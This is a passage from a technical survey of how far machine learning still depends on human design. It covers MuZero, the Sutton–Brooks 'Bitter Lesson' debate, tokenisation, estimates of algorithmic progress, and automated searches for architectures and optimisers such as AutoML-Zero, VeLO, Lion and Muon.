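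MuZero's designers still gave it some of the rules. At the start of each search, it received a list of the legal moves in the actual position, but not in later positions in the search. An ordinary game program carried out the chosen move, ended the game when the rules required it and supplied the result as the reward. The search also assumed that two players take turns and want opposite results. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In 57 Atari games, it worked from the screen, the list of joystick actions and the score, and its median result was higher than any earlier program's.

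Chess engines have since moved the same way. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, and by 2024 they had deleted the last of the engine's hand-written scoring formula, a distant descendant of Shannon's, but kept its hand-written search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), a DeepMind team presented a network that played without search and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. But the network had learned from positions that Stockfish had already searched, so its training still depended on search.

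### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), drew a general conclusion from histories like these. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, and that this always helps at first. Later the programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Methods that can use much more computation then overtake them, and the two that seem to scale without limit are search and learning. He thought researchers make this mistake because the available computation looks almost fixed over the few years a typical project lasts, so human knowledge seems to be the main way to do better. Over a slightly longer time, computation becomes vastly cheaper.

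In 2019 David Wu added some human knowledge of Go back to a program of the AlphaZero type, called KataGo, and estimated how much computation this saved in training. Go-specific inputs reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.55. Having the network also predict the final score and who would own each point on the board reduced it by a factor of 1.65, for a combined factor of about 2.6. If the price of computation halves every two years, someone who knew nothing about Go could get the same saving by waiting less than three years. The knowledge was still well worth having for Wu, who had a small budget and wanted a strong program that year.

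Sutton's essay simplifies some of the history. He attributes the chess champion Garry Kasparov's 1997 defeat by IBM's Deep Blue to massive search. Deep Blue did examine around 200 million positions a second, but it scored them with about 8,000 features that its engineers had designed with the help of grandmasters.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. People had designed convolution so that networks would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They had to design an architecture and a training procedure for most new problems. They also labelled huge sets of examples, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly. He wanted any comparison to count the total cost, including the electricity and the people.

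He also gave an example of knowledge he thought networks lacked. A network had read a stop sign with stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no person would make, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers had calculated where to put the stickers to fool that network.

Sutton and Brooks agree more than their titles suggest. Sutton accepted that modern vision networks still used convolution, and he wanted people to keep designing methods that let machines discover things. Brooks counted all human work as ingenuity, including that kind. They disagree about whether structures like convolution are a temporary aid, and whether people will always need to contribute about as much ingenuity somewhere. Later experiments have tested both points.

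### Vision without convolution

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, an architecture for text in which every token can draw information directly from the others. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, also at Google, applied it to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and treats each patch like a word. It has no built-in preference for combining neighbouring patches, and it has to learn which patches are neighbours from a list of numbers that it attaches to each position and adjusts during training.

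Whether Vision Transformers outperformed convolutional networks depended on the number of training images. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, Vision Transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size, and larger Vision Transformers did worse than smaller ones. With 14 million images, the two kinds of network performed about equally well. With 300 million images from a private Google collection, the best Vision Transformer classified 88.6% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter of the computation to train.

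This looks like the pattern Sutton described, but two later results complicate it. A team at Facebook trained a Vision Transformer on ImageNet alone and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 81.8%, mainly by distorting and mixing the training images more aggressively. The people who chose the distortions supplied some of the knowledge that the architecture lacked. In 2023, DeepMind's *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* reported that convolutional networks performed as well as Vision Transformers when trained on about 4 billion images with about as much compute as the largest Vision Transformers had used.

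So convolution helps a great deal when data are scarce and very little when they are plentiful, but it doesn't seem to limit a network's performance. Sutton's warning that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way may apply much more to detailed knowledge, such as a list of chess patterns, than to a broad assumption that is almost always true. Brooks's point about labels is also weaker now. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) learned general-purpose image features from about 1.7 billion images without labels, although its designers still chose how to select those images from a much larger pool.

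### Text without tokens

Tokenisation is a hand-made step that has lasted much longer. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes (a byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one English letter) and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often. In the text "low lower lowest", the pair "l" and "o" occurs three times, so the method joins them into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low". After many thousands of steps on a large sample of text, it has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The counting is automatic, but people choose the method, the sample and the size of the vocabulary, and the language model can't change the result during training. A model that receives "lowest" as one or two tokens doesn't receive its letters separately, which is one reason language models have had trouble with spelling.

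Models use tokens instead of bytes to reduce computation. An English token averages about four bytes, so a model that reads bytes has to process a sequence four times as long. In a standard Transformer, the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the length, so the byte model makes 16 times as many.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), by Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta, reduced the computation needed to process bytes by grouping them into patches of varying length. A small separate model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins wherever the prediction is uncertain. The end of a long name is easy to predict, so it can share a patch with the letters before it, while the next word often starts a new one. At sizes up to 8 billion parameters, these models matched Meta's Llama 3 design when trained with the same amount of computation, and could need as little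 as half the computation to run. In tests where both kinds of model used the same computation to run, byte models with long patches performed worse than token models with little training, but better as training computation increased.

In 2025, Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu introduced H-Net, which learns where to put chunk boundaries during ordinary training, without a separate model. It compares its internal descriptions of neighbouring bytes and starts a new chunk where they differ. H-Net outperformed a token-based Transformer with the same data and computation, and a version that formed chunks of chunks matched a Transformer twice its size. The advantage was greater for Chinese, computer code and DNA, where the usual ways of splitting text work less well. But Hwang, Wang and Gu still set the average chunk length and the number of levels, and they tested only fairly small models.

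The Allen Institute for AI made Bolmo (December 2025) by converting an existing token-based model with 7 billion parameters into a byte-level one, using less than 1% of the data that training such a model normally takes. This suggests that most of what a model learns from tokens does not depend on them. It also means that tokenisation had already reduced the computation needed for the most demanding part of the training. As with convolution, learning has begun to replace the hand-made step only at a scale where the benefit justifies the extra computation.

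### Measuring algorithmic progress

The total contribution of design work is usually measured by algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 EfficientNet, a network whose basic layout came partly from an automated search, could be trained to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with 44 times fewer FLOP (arithmetic operations). Spread over seven years, this is a factor of 44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7 a year, or a halving of the computation about every 15 months. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of training further, since the measure counts only operations.

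For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated a faster rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted their prediction error with an equation that is roughly

L = E + A / (N·eᵃᵗ)ᵅ + B / (D·eᵇᵗ)ᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, t the year, and E the error that no model can avoid. The terms with t make a later model behave as if it had more parameters and more text than it really does. Because training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, adding a and b gives the yearly growth in "effective" computation. The required computation halved about every eight months.

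Prediction error is a poor measure of whether a model can solve problems, and most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two predicted the model's score. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The scale also let them estimate how fast the computation needed to reach a given capability was falling.

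The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. For each score on a benchmark index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models that reached that score with less computation than any earlier model, and draws a line through them.

| Source | Models | Yearly fall in computation | Range |
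|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | mostly recent | 6×, or 10× and 20× with other methods | 2× to 50× for the 6× figure |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× for its forecast of 20× for the next year |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects most of these ranges. They are so wide that the estimates barely contradict each other, and the estimates also measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The other two also capture some of the gains from later training, including methods that teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10× on some benchmarks, but these models also use much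 more computation to answer each question, and none of these estimates accounts for that.

Catching up is also easier than going first. A laboratory can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took 3% of the computation to train. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the computation needed to train BERT first. For this reason MIRI calls its figure "catch-up" progress.

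The data are also sparse, and a trend fitted to three or four models can be very misleading. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from those two models would give an implausible efficiency gain of 5¹², or 244 million, times a year. The fitted equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate several times too high or too low. Laboratories have also trained some models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

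Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, argues that three well-known figures, all implying halving times of six to eight months, are almost unrelated. Two concern the cost of training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model, whose fall the essay attributes mostly to distillation.

Ho's own best guess, in the Epoch AI article, is 10× a year once later training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. A simple check gives a lower figure of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. The evidence probably doesn't allow a more precise estimate than "several times a year", which matters because forecasters put such rates directly into their models of when AGI will arrive.

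### Where the progress came from

These estimates don't separate the contributions of individual inventions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured those contributions in small experiments. They started with a modern Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, such as a newer optimiser or a different way of marking each token's position, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move to the Transformer from the older LSTM (an architecture that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary), gave 21.7×. Making all the changes together gave only 7.9×, so the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

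The 7.9× total is far smaller than the 22,000× that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. The team attributes the gap to inventions whose value depends on scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the avoidable part of the error fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers, where C is the training computation. To match the error of an LSTM trained with computation C, a Transformer needs computation proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The saving therefore grows as C^0.28, almost doubling with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation.

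Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives a gain of 352×. Correcting an error in how to divide compute between model size and training text gives another 3.7×. In 2020 a team at OpenAI had advised that a tenfold larger compute budget should go mostly into a bigger model, with about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 a DeepMind team working on a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally. All the other improvements contribute 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the gains multiply, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total.

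This means that a person with a small computer got far less from the algorithmic progress of the 2010s than a large company did. It also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline architecture. If a company trains the same modern architecture every year with a growing budget, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

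The extrapolation is long, since the largest model had 29 million parameters, and few people have studied how to train LSTMs well at scale. When the team widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter and kept the measured results fixed, the estimated total ranged from 485× to almost 36,000×. An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000×, which the 2026 revision reduced by a factor of about six. In every variation they tried, a few scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the measured progress.

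Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly strengthened that claim. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August, points out that Gundlach and colleagues assigned a fixed gain of 2× to mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. Two other studies found gains of 7× and 20×, both growing with scale. Forethought suspects that training by reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models, also works much better in large models, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

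The other main candidate is data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training text explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. This is plausible because model designs have changed less than the estimated efficiency gains would suggest. As the Epoch AI article notes, almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a rate of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two recognisably Transformer models.

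Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training every combination of seven model designs and seven public text collections dating from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest design by 3.7, as measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Here too the gains did not multiply. Changing both together reduced the computation needed by about 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44×.

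This appears to support Brooks, who had said that human work would move into the data. But the best recent collection in the experiment used a trained classifier to select the text most likely to help, so a machine was already doing some of the selecting. The advantage may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect large models to cope better with poor text, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, reports that a model with enough computation does best with no filtering. Patel and Han add that the main value of new designs may be that they let engineers train much larger models without the process breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure.

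Good ideas are also harder to recognise on small models. On the smallest models that Gundlach and colleagues compared, the Transformer and all later improvements together gave only a 7.9× gain, and the team thinks some useful changes might even make small models worse. This is a particular problem for automated search, which has to try thousands of candidates and usually has enough compute to test them only on small models.

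## Searching for architectures, programs and optimisers, 2016 to 2023

Most neural networks can be specified by listing how many layers they have, what size the filters are in each, and which layers connect to which, so any program that can write such a list can propose an architecture. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a network at Google to do this. Their work started a wave of research on automating architecture design, which experts had done by hand since AlexNet.

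### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le's controller was a small recurrent network that generated a list of design choices one at a time. For each layer it picked a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and the earlier layers whose output the new layer would also receive. It drew each choice at random, with probabilities that depended on the previous choices. A computer then built the network described by the list, trained it for 50 passes over 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and measured its accuracy on another 5,000.

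The reward R was the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes. Cubing makes gains near the top count for more: going from 50% to 55% raises R by 0.04, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.13. The controller's parameters then changed in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log p,

where p is the probability the controller gave to the list it wrote, ∇ log p is the direction that makes that list more likely, and b is a running average of recent rewards. If an architecture beat the recent average, the controller became more likely to make the same choices again.

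For a 15-layer network, this menu allows about 10²⁷ combinations of filters, and optional connections between layers raise the total to about 5 × 10⁵⁸. The controller tried 12,800 architectures, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the search took two weeks, which is about 11,000 GPU-days.

The search produced a 15-layer network with an error of 5.50%. Zoph and Le then fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarising neighbouring points, and had the controller choose 13 blocks of three layers each. This lowered the error to 4.47%. Adding 40 filters to every layer by hand made the network five times larger and lowered the error to 3.65%. This fell between the errors of the best hand-designed networks of the time, two versions of DenseNet, at 3.74% and 3.46%.

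They also had the controller design a recurrent cell, the unit that a text-reading network applies at every word. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, where the best earlier model had 66.0. (Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction penalty, so a value of 62 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 62 words.)

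### Random search as a check

When a search finds a good architecture, the result may be due to the search method or to the search space. Choosing architectures at random from the same space helps to separate the two effects. Zoph and Le ran this control for the recurrent cell and found that their controller did clearly better than random search. Later projects were less careful, and some compared their methods with a single random architecture or with two dozen.

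Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with a fair compute budget. They used the search space of DARTS, a leading method from 2018 that blends all the possible operations on each connection and adjusts the blend by gradient descent. The DARTS designers had fixed most of the network in advance. For images, the network was a stack of 20 small cells, and the search decided only how to wire four points inside a cell and which operation to put on each connection. The options were two kinds of convolution in two sizes, two kinds of pooling, or nothing.

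Li and Talwalkar tested two forms of random search. One began training hundreds of random architectures and stopped the weaker ones early. The other trained one large network containing every candidate, updating a random part of it at each step, and then ranked thousands of candidates by how well they performed with the shared weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
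| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Earlier random baseline with few candidates | 3.29% | 59.4 |

The first three had similar budgets, about ten GPU-days for images and at most two for text. Results from random search with shared weights varied between runs. Its test error on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% over six runs, and a second run on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5. DARTS was probably still slightly better, but by far less than in its published comparison.

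Almost any sensible wiring of the parts in this search space performs well, so the results are due mostly to the people who designed the cell and the training procedure. Automated search still contributed something, because even random search has to train and compare hundreds of candidates. The result doesn't apply directly to Zoph and Le's original space, which was larger and less refined and which Li and Talwalkar did not test.

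On Penn Treebank, an improvement in ordinary training technique let a hand-designed cell outperform the one designed by Zoph and Le's controller. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, reached a perplexity of 57.3 once researchers had found a better way to keep it from memorising the training text, compared with 62.4 for the controller's cell.

Li and Talwalkar also found that short tests can rank candidates badly. They trained four architectures from separate DARTS runs for 100 passes and then for 600. The best architecture after 100 passes was the worst after 600, and the best after 600 had been third. Of 12 papers on architecture search from the main conferences of 2018 and 2019, none provided everything needed to repeat its results exactly.

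### AutoML-Zero

Le and other researchers at Google concluded that a search space built by experts limits what a search can discover. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove as much expert design as they could. Their programs had a small memory and 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, of roughly high-school level, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. The search space included no ready-made layers, gradients or neural networks.

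Each program has three functions. Setup runs once and can fill the memory with starting values. Predict receives an example's inputs and must write its answer to a fixed place in memory. Learn receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. During training, the evaluator runs Predict and then Learn on each example. Afterwards, it runs only Predict on new examples and measures the accuracy. A program's score is its median accuracy over several tasks.

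A program that fits a weighted sum shows how this works. Setup stores a learning rate of 0.1 and leaves the weights at zero. Predict multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results. Learn has four instructions:

1. Subtract the prediction from the correct answer.
2. Multiply the difference by the learning rate.
3. Multiply the inputs by that number.
4. Add the result to the weights.

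With inputs (1, 2) and a correct answer of 5, the program first predicts 0. The error is 5, so the program adds 0.5 × (1, 2) to the weights, and its next prediction for the same inputs is 2.5. This update is gradient descent, although none of the operations computes a gradient.

The evolutionary search began with a population of empty programs. In each of many cycles, it deleted the oldest program, picked a few others at random, copied the best of them and usually mutated the copy. A mutation inserted or removed one instruction, rewrote a whole function at random, or changed one detail of an instruction, such as a constant or the place where it stored its result.

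Good programs were extremely rare. Even when the team allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the length of each function, only about one in 10 million randomly generated programs for the weighted-sum problem did better than a hand-written version. For slightly harder problems the rate fell as low as one in 10¹². A single processor core testing 10,000 programs a second would need about three years to test that many. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest problem, and its lead grew as the problems got harder and good programs became rarer. Li and Talwalkar had found the opposite because their search space was packed with good solutions, so the choice of search method hardly mattered.

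The best-known result of the evolutionary search was a neural network. The team labelled data with small two-layer "teacher" networks and again limited the search to the operations such networks need. When programs were scored on a single task, evolution produced one that contained the teacher's formula, with the teacher's weights written in as constants. No fixed set of weights could fit up to 100 tasks with different teachers, so scoring programs on all of them led to code that learned the weights. The choice of tasks determined what the search discovered, as in the earlier example of three update rules.

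The evolved Learn function had eight instructions and, like backpropagation, passed the error back from the second layer to the first. However, it updated the second layer using only whether each unit was on or off, while exact gradient descent uses how strongly each unit was active.

In the most open experiment, the team removed these restrictions and ran 10,000 processes for five days. Each task was to distinguish two CIFAR-10 categories, using images that a random projection had reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. In 13 of 20 runs, the winning program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of categories it had not seen. After some tuning, the best program classified 84.1% of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simple linear method. This program used versions of four techniques that people already knew: adding noise to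 its inputs, multiplying pairs of inputs together, scaling its gradients to a standard length, and predicting with the sum of all its past weights.

This was far below the state of the art. The program misclassified 16% of images with only two categories to choose from, while Zoph and Le's network had misclassified 3.65% with ten. The search space could not express convolution. It also lacked loops, so evolution would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately.

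People also had to do a good deal of work after the search. Evolution sometimes produced an expression that happened to equal a good learning rate for its own tasks but would be wrong for others. The researchers looked for such expressions by hand and replaced them with constants they could tune. They acknowledged that their search space still had a human bias, although it was much weaker than in earlier work.

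### Update rules made of neural networks

Other groups left the architecture alone and searched for a better optimiser, the usual name for an update rule with its settings. Schmidhuber and the Bengio brothers had tried this with tiny networks around 1990. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, revived it at DeepMind by replacing the formula with a neural network. Their rule was

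θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(∇f(θₜ), φ),

where θ stands for the parameters of the network in training, f for its loss, and g for a second, very small network with parameters φ. The network g was an LSTM, so it could remember past gradients. It looked at one parameter of the larger network at a time and used the same φ for all of them. This kept g small, however many parameters the larger network had.

In the inner loop, g trained a network for 100 steps. The outer loop added up the losses from those steps and used backpropagation to find how changing φ would have lowered the total. It then adjusted φ with Adam, a human-designed optimiser.

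The learned rule beat Adam and three other standard optimisers at training a network with 20 hidden units to read handwritten digits. It still beat them when the team doubled the number of units, added a layer or trained for twice as long. Each unit applied a smooth function, the sigmoid, to its input, and the rule failed when the team replaced this with the ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. Adam works with both functions. For a convolutional network, the team needed two learned rules, one for each type of layer.

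The obvious remedy was to train the rule on many more kinds of task. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) did this with about 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The team's software generated tasks at random, mixing architectures, datasets and sizes. An LSTM tracked each block of parameters and produced the weights of a tiny network, with four units in each hidden layer, that calculated the updates. The outer loop improved the LSTM by making small random changes to its parameters and checking whether the trained models ended with a lower loss.

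Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which took under an hour on one chip. On every task it reached a given loss in fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% it also beat a close relative of Adam whose settings they had chosen from 1,000 trials. Without being programmed to, VeLO had learned to start with small steps and to shrink them again towards the end, as people do.

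The VeLO paper also reports the optimiser's failures. VeLO underperformed on models with more than about 500 million parameters and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters. It also did worse on runs of more than 200,000 steps. In a simulation where an ant-like robot had to learn to walk, the robot learned only to stand still under one of the two training methods tried with VeLO. All of these cases were far from the tasks VeLO was trained on.

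A year later, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO independently on four larger tasks from a public benchmark and disputed three of the main claims:

- **No settings to tune.** VeLO has to know in advance how many steps the run will last. On one task it reached the target training loss in time only when told a figure 25% too low, and on another only when told the full figure.
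- **Better results.** After the same number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four tasks. The other optimisers used their default settings, with no tuning.
- **Faster training.** VeLO did not reach the targets for training loss faster than its competitors.

On ImageNet, VeLO had the lowest loss on new images of any optimiser tested, although its training loss was more than twice Adam's. But the argument for using 4,000 TPU-months to train it was that a general-purpose optimiser would make up for this by speeding up everyone's later work. Rezk and colleagues suggested that the original small tasks were too similar to VeLO's training tasks to show whether it was general.

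### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, returned to searching for short programs. This Google team included Real and Le from AutoML-Zero, but it did not start the search from scratch this time. It supplied the programs with gradients and a choice of 45 mathematical functions, and began with copies of AdamW. AdamW was the version of Adam that most laboratories used, and it also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay). A random search of 2 million programs in the same space found nothing as good as AdamW.

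Each search ran on 100 TPUs for about three days and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The software detected that about 90% of them were duplicates of earlier programs, so it had to run only 20,000 to 30,000. In total, the searches used about 3,000 TPU-days, or roughly 100 TPU-months, a fortieth of the compute used for VeLO.

To test so many candidate programs, the team used models that trained in under 20 minutes, although the runs they cared about were over 10,000 times larger. In many searches, the score on the small models kept rising while performance on a model 500 times larger began to fall, because the candidates had become specialised to the small tests. So the team put the most promising candidates through a series of larger tests and kept those that still did well.

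The winning program, after software had removed its redundant lines, was still odd. It capped each gradient, took its arcsine and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that had no effect on later steps. Its core, with g for the gradient and v for a stored average, was

m = 0.101g + 0.899v

step direction = m / √(m²)

new v = −0.109g + 1.109m.

The second line divides a number by its own size, which leaves only its sign, +1 or −1. The last line looks strange because it has a negative weight, but substituting the first line into it gives

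new v = 0.003g + 0.997v,

which is an ordinary running average that changes slowly. Chen and colleagues dropped the arcsine and the other extra lines, rounded the numbers and named the result Lion:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − ηu

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here w is the parameter, m is now the slow average, η is the learning rate, and the formulas leave out weight decay. Rounding the discovered numbers 0.899 and 1.109 to 0.9 and 1.1 before multiplying them gives 0.99, whereas the unrounded product is about 0.997. The rounding shortens the average's reach from about 330 steps to about 100. People therefore made consequential decisions in turning the program that evolution found into the rule that others now use.

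Adam also keeps a running average of the gradient, but it divides this by the square root of a second average, of the squared gradient:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η × m/√v.

Take two parameters whose gradients have both averaged 2, one fairly steady and the other very noisy. Both now receive a gradient of −5.

| | Steady parameter | Noisy parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient before the step | 2 | 2 |
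| Average squared gradient before the step | 16 | 1,600 |
| Adam: new m | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Adam: new √v | 4.00 | 39.98 |
| Adam: amount subtracted from w | 0.325η | 0.033η |
| Lion: 0.9m + 0.1g | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Lion: amount subtracted from w | η | η |

Adam moves the noisy parameter a tenth as far as the steady one. Lion moves both by the full learning rate η, so it needs a smaller η than Adam does. Lion also stores one average per parameter instead of two, which saves 4 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters at 32-bit precision.

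Chen and colleagues reported that Lion reduced the computation needed to pretrain Vision Transformers by up to a factor of five and raised their accuracy on ImageNet by up to two percentage points. The gains for language models were smaller, and on some large text datasets they were not statistically significant. Lion also lost much of its advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples. Google nevertheless used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search advertisements.

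Signum, published before Lion, updates weights using the sign of a running average of the gradient. Lion reduces to Signum if its two averages use the same decay rate. The search added the use of a faster average for the step and a slower one for the memory carried between steps. Earlier automated searches could not have found this because their search spaces fixed how the average worked.

Later tests suggest that Lion is useful but does not replace AdamW. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared many optimisers and found that Lion and several others benefited from larger batches. On a model with 124 million parameters, many optimisers beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW narrowed the gap to some of the leaders as training continued. AdEMAMix, a hand-designed method, performed best overall in those longer runs.

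*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates. It treats this as independent evidence that such updates work, although its rule also kept Adam's division. The two searches may agree partly because of a shared weakness, since both judged candidates on short runs. The 2025 search used runs of only 500 steps, and its rule relied more on recent gradients than Adam does, which may suit short training better than long.

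### Muon and the optimisers in use in 2026

The strongest challenger to AdamW was Muon, a hand-designed optimiser that Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024. It uses the fact that most of a network's parameters form matrices, whereas Adam and Lion treat each parameter separately. For each matrix, Muon keeps a running average of the gradient and orthogonalises it, keeping the directions in which the averaged matrix acts but making their strengths equal.

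If the averaged gradient is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), it stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. Muon sets both factors to 1, which gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Lion takes the sign of each entry, which gives a matrix of ones. That matrix stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 2 but turns the weaker direction, (1, −1), into zero.

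Calculating these factors exactly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The simplest form replaces the matrix X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX in each round, which changes each factor s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Muon's version brings the factors close to 1 in fewer rounds.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), AdamW was the default optimiser for almost a decade, and Muon is its first serious challenger. The guide lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with Muon. Developers still use AdamW for the parameters that Muon doesn't suit, such as the numbers that represent each token. Most American laboratories no longer publish such details about their largest models, but none of the optimisers reported for these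 large runs came from an automated search.

Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on whether one measures by data or by training time. Its supporters say it saves about half the computation. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026) compared the two optimisers on two small language models and two vision models. Muon won every time when both saw the same data. Measured by training time, Muon still won for vision, but AdamW won for language because the standard Muon code took up over half of the training time. Muon's performance also suffered more than AdamW's when the settings were badly chosen. The optimiser usually takes a smaller share of the time in much larger models, so the result for language may not hold there.

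*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) pretrained models of 1.2 billion parameters with Muon or AdamW, using eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and then fine-tuned them on example answers. A model that used Muon throughout solved 33.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% for AdamW throughout. Pretraining with Muon and fine-tuning with AdamW gave 30.8%, so part of the benefit remained after the switch.

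Work on learned optimisers has continued and now takes much less compute. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) addresses the long runs on which VeLO failed. Its method, ELO, stores partly trained networks and resumes training them later, so the outer loop can learn about late training without starting every run from the beginning.

*Celo2* (2026) reports a learned update rule that took 4.5 GPU-hours to train, compared with nearly 3 million TPU-hours for VeLO, though the chips differ. The rule remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those it had trained on, and outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW. These are the developers' own comparisons, as VeLO's first results were, and 1.3 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026. The developers attribute the improvement to better training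 of the rule and to a simpler form with normalised updates, which they designed themselves.

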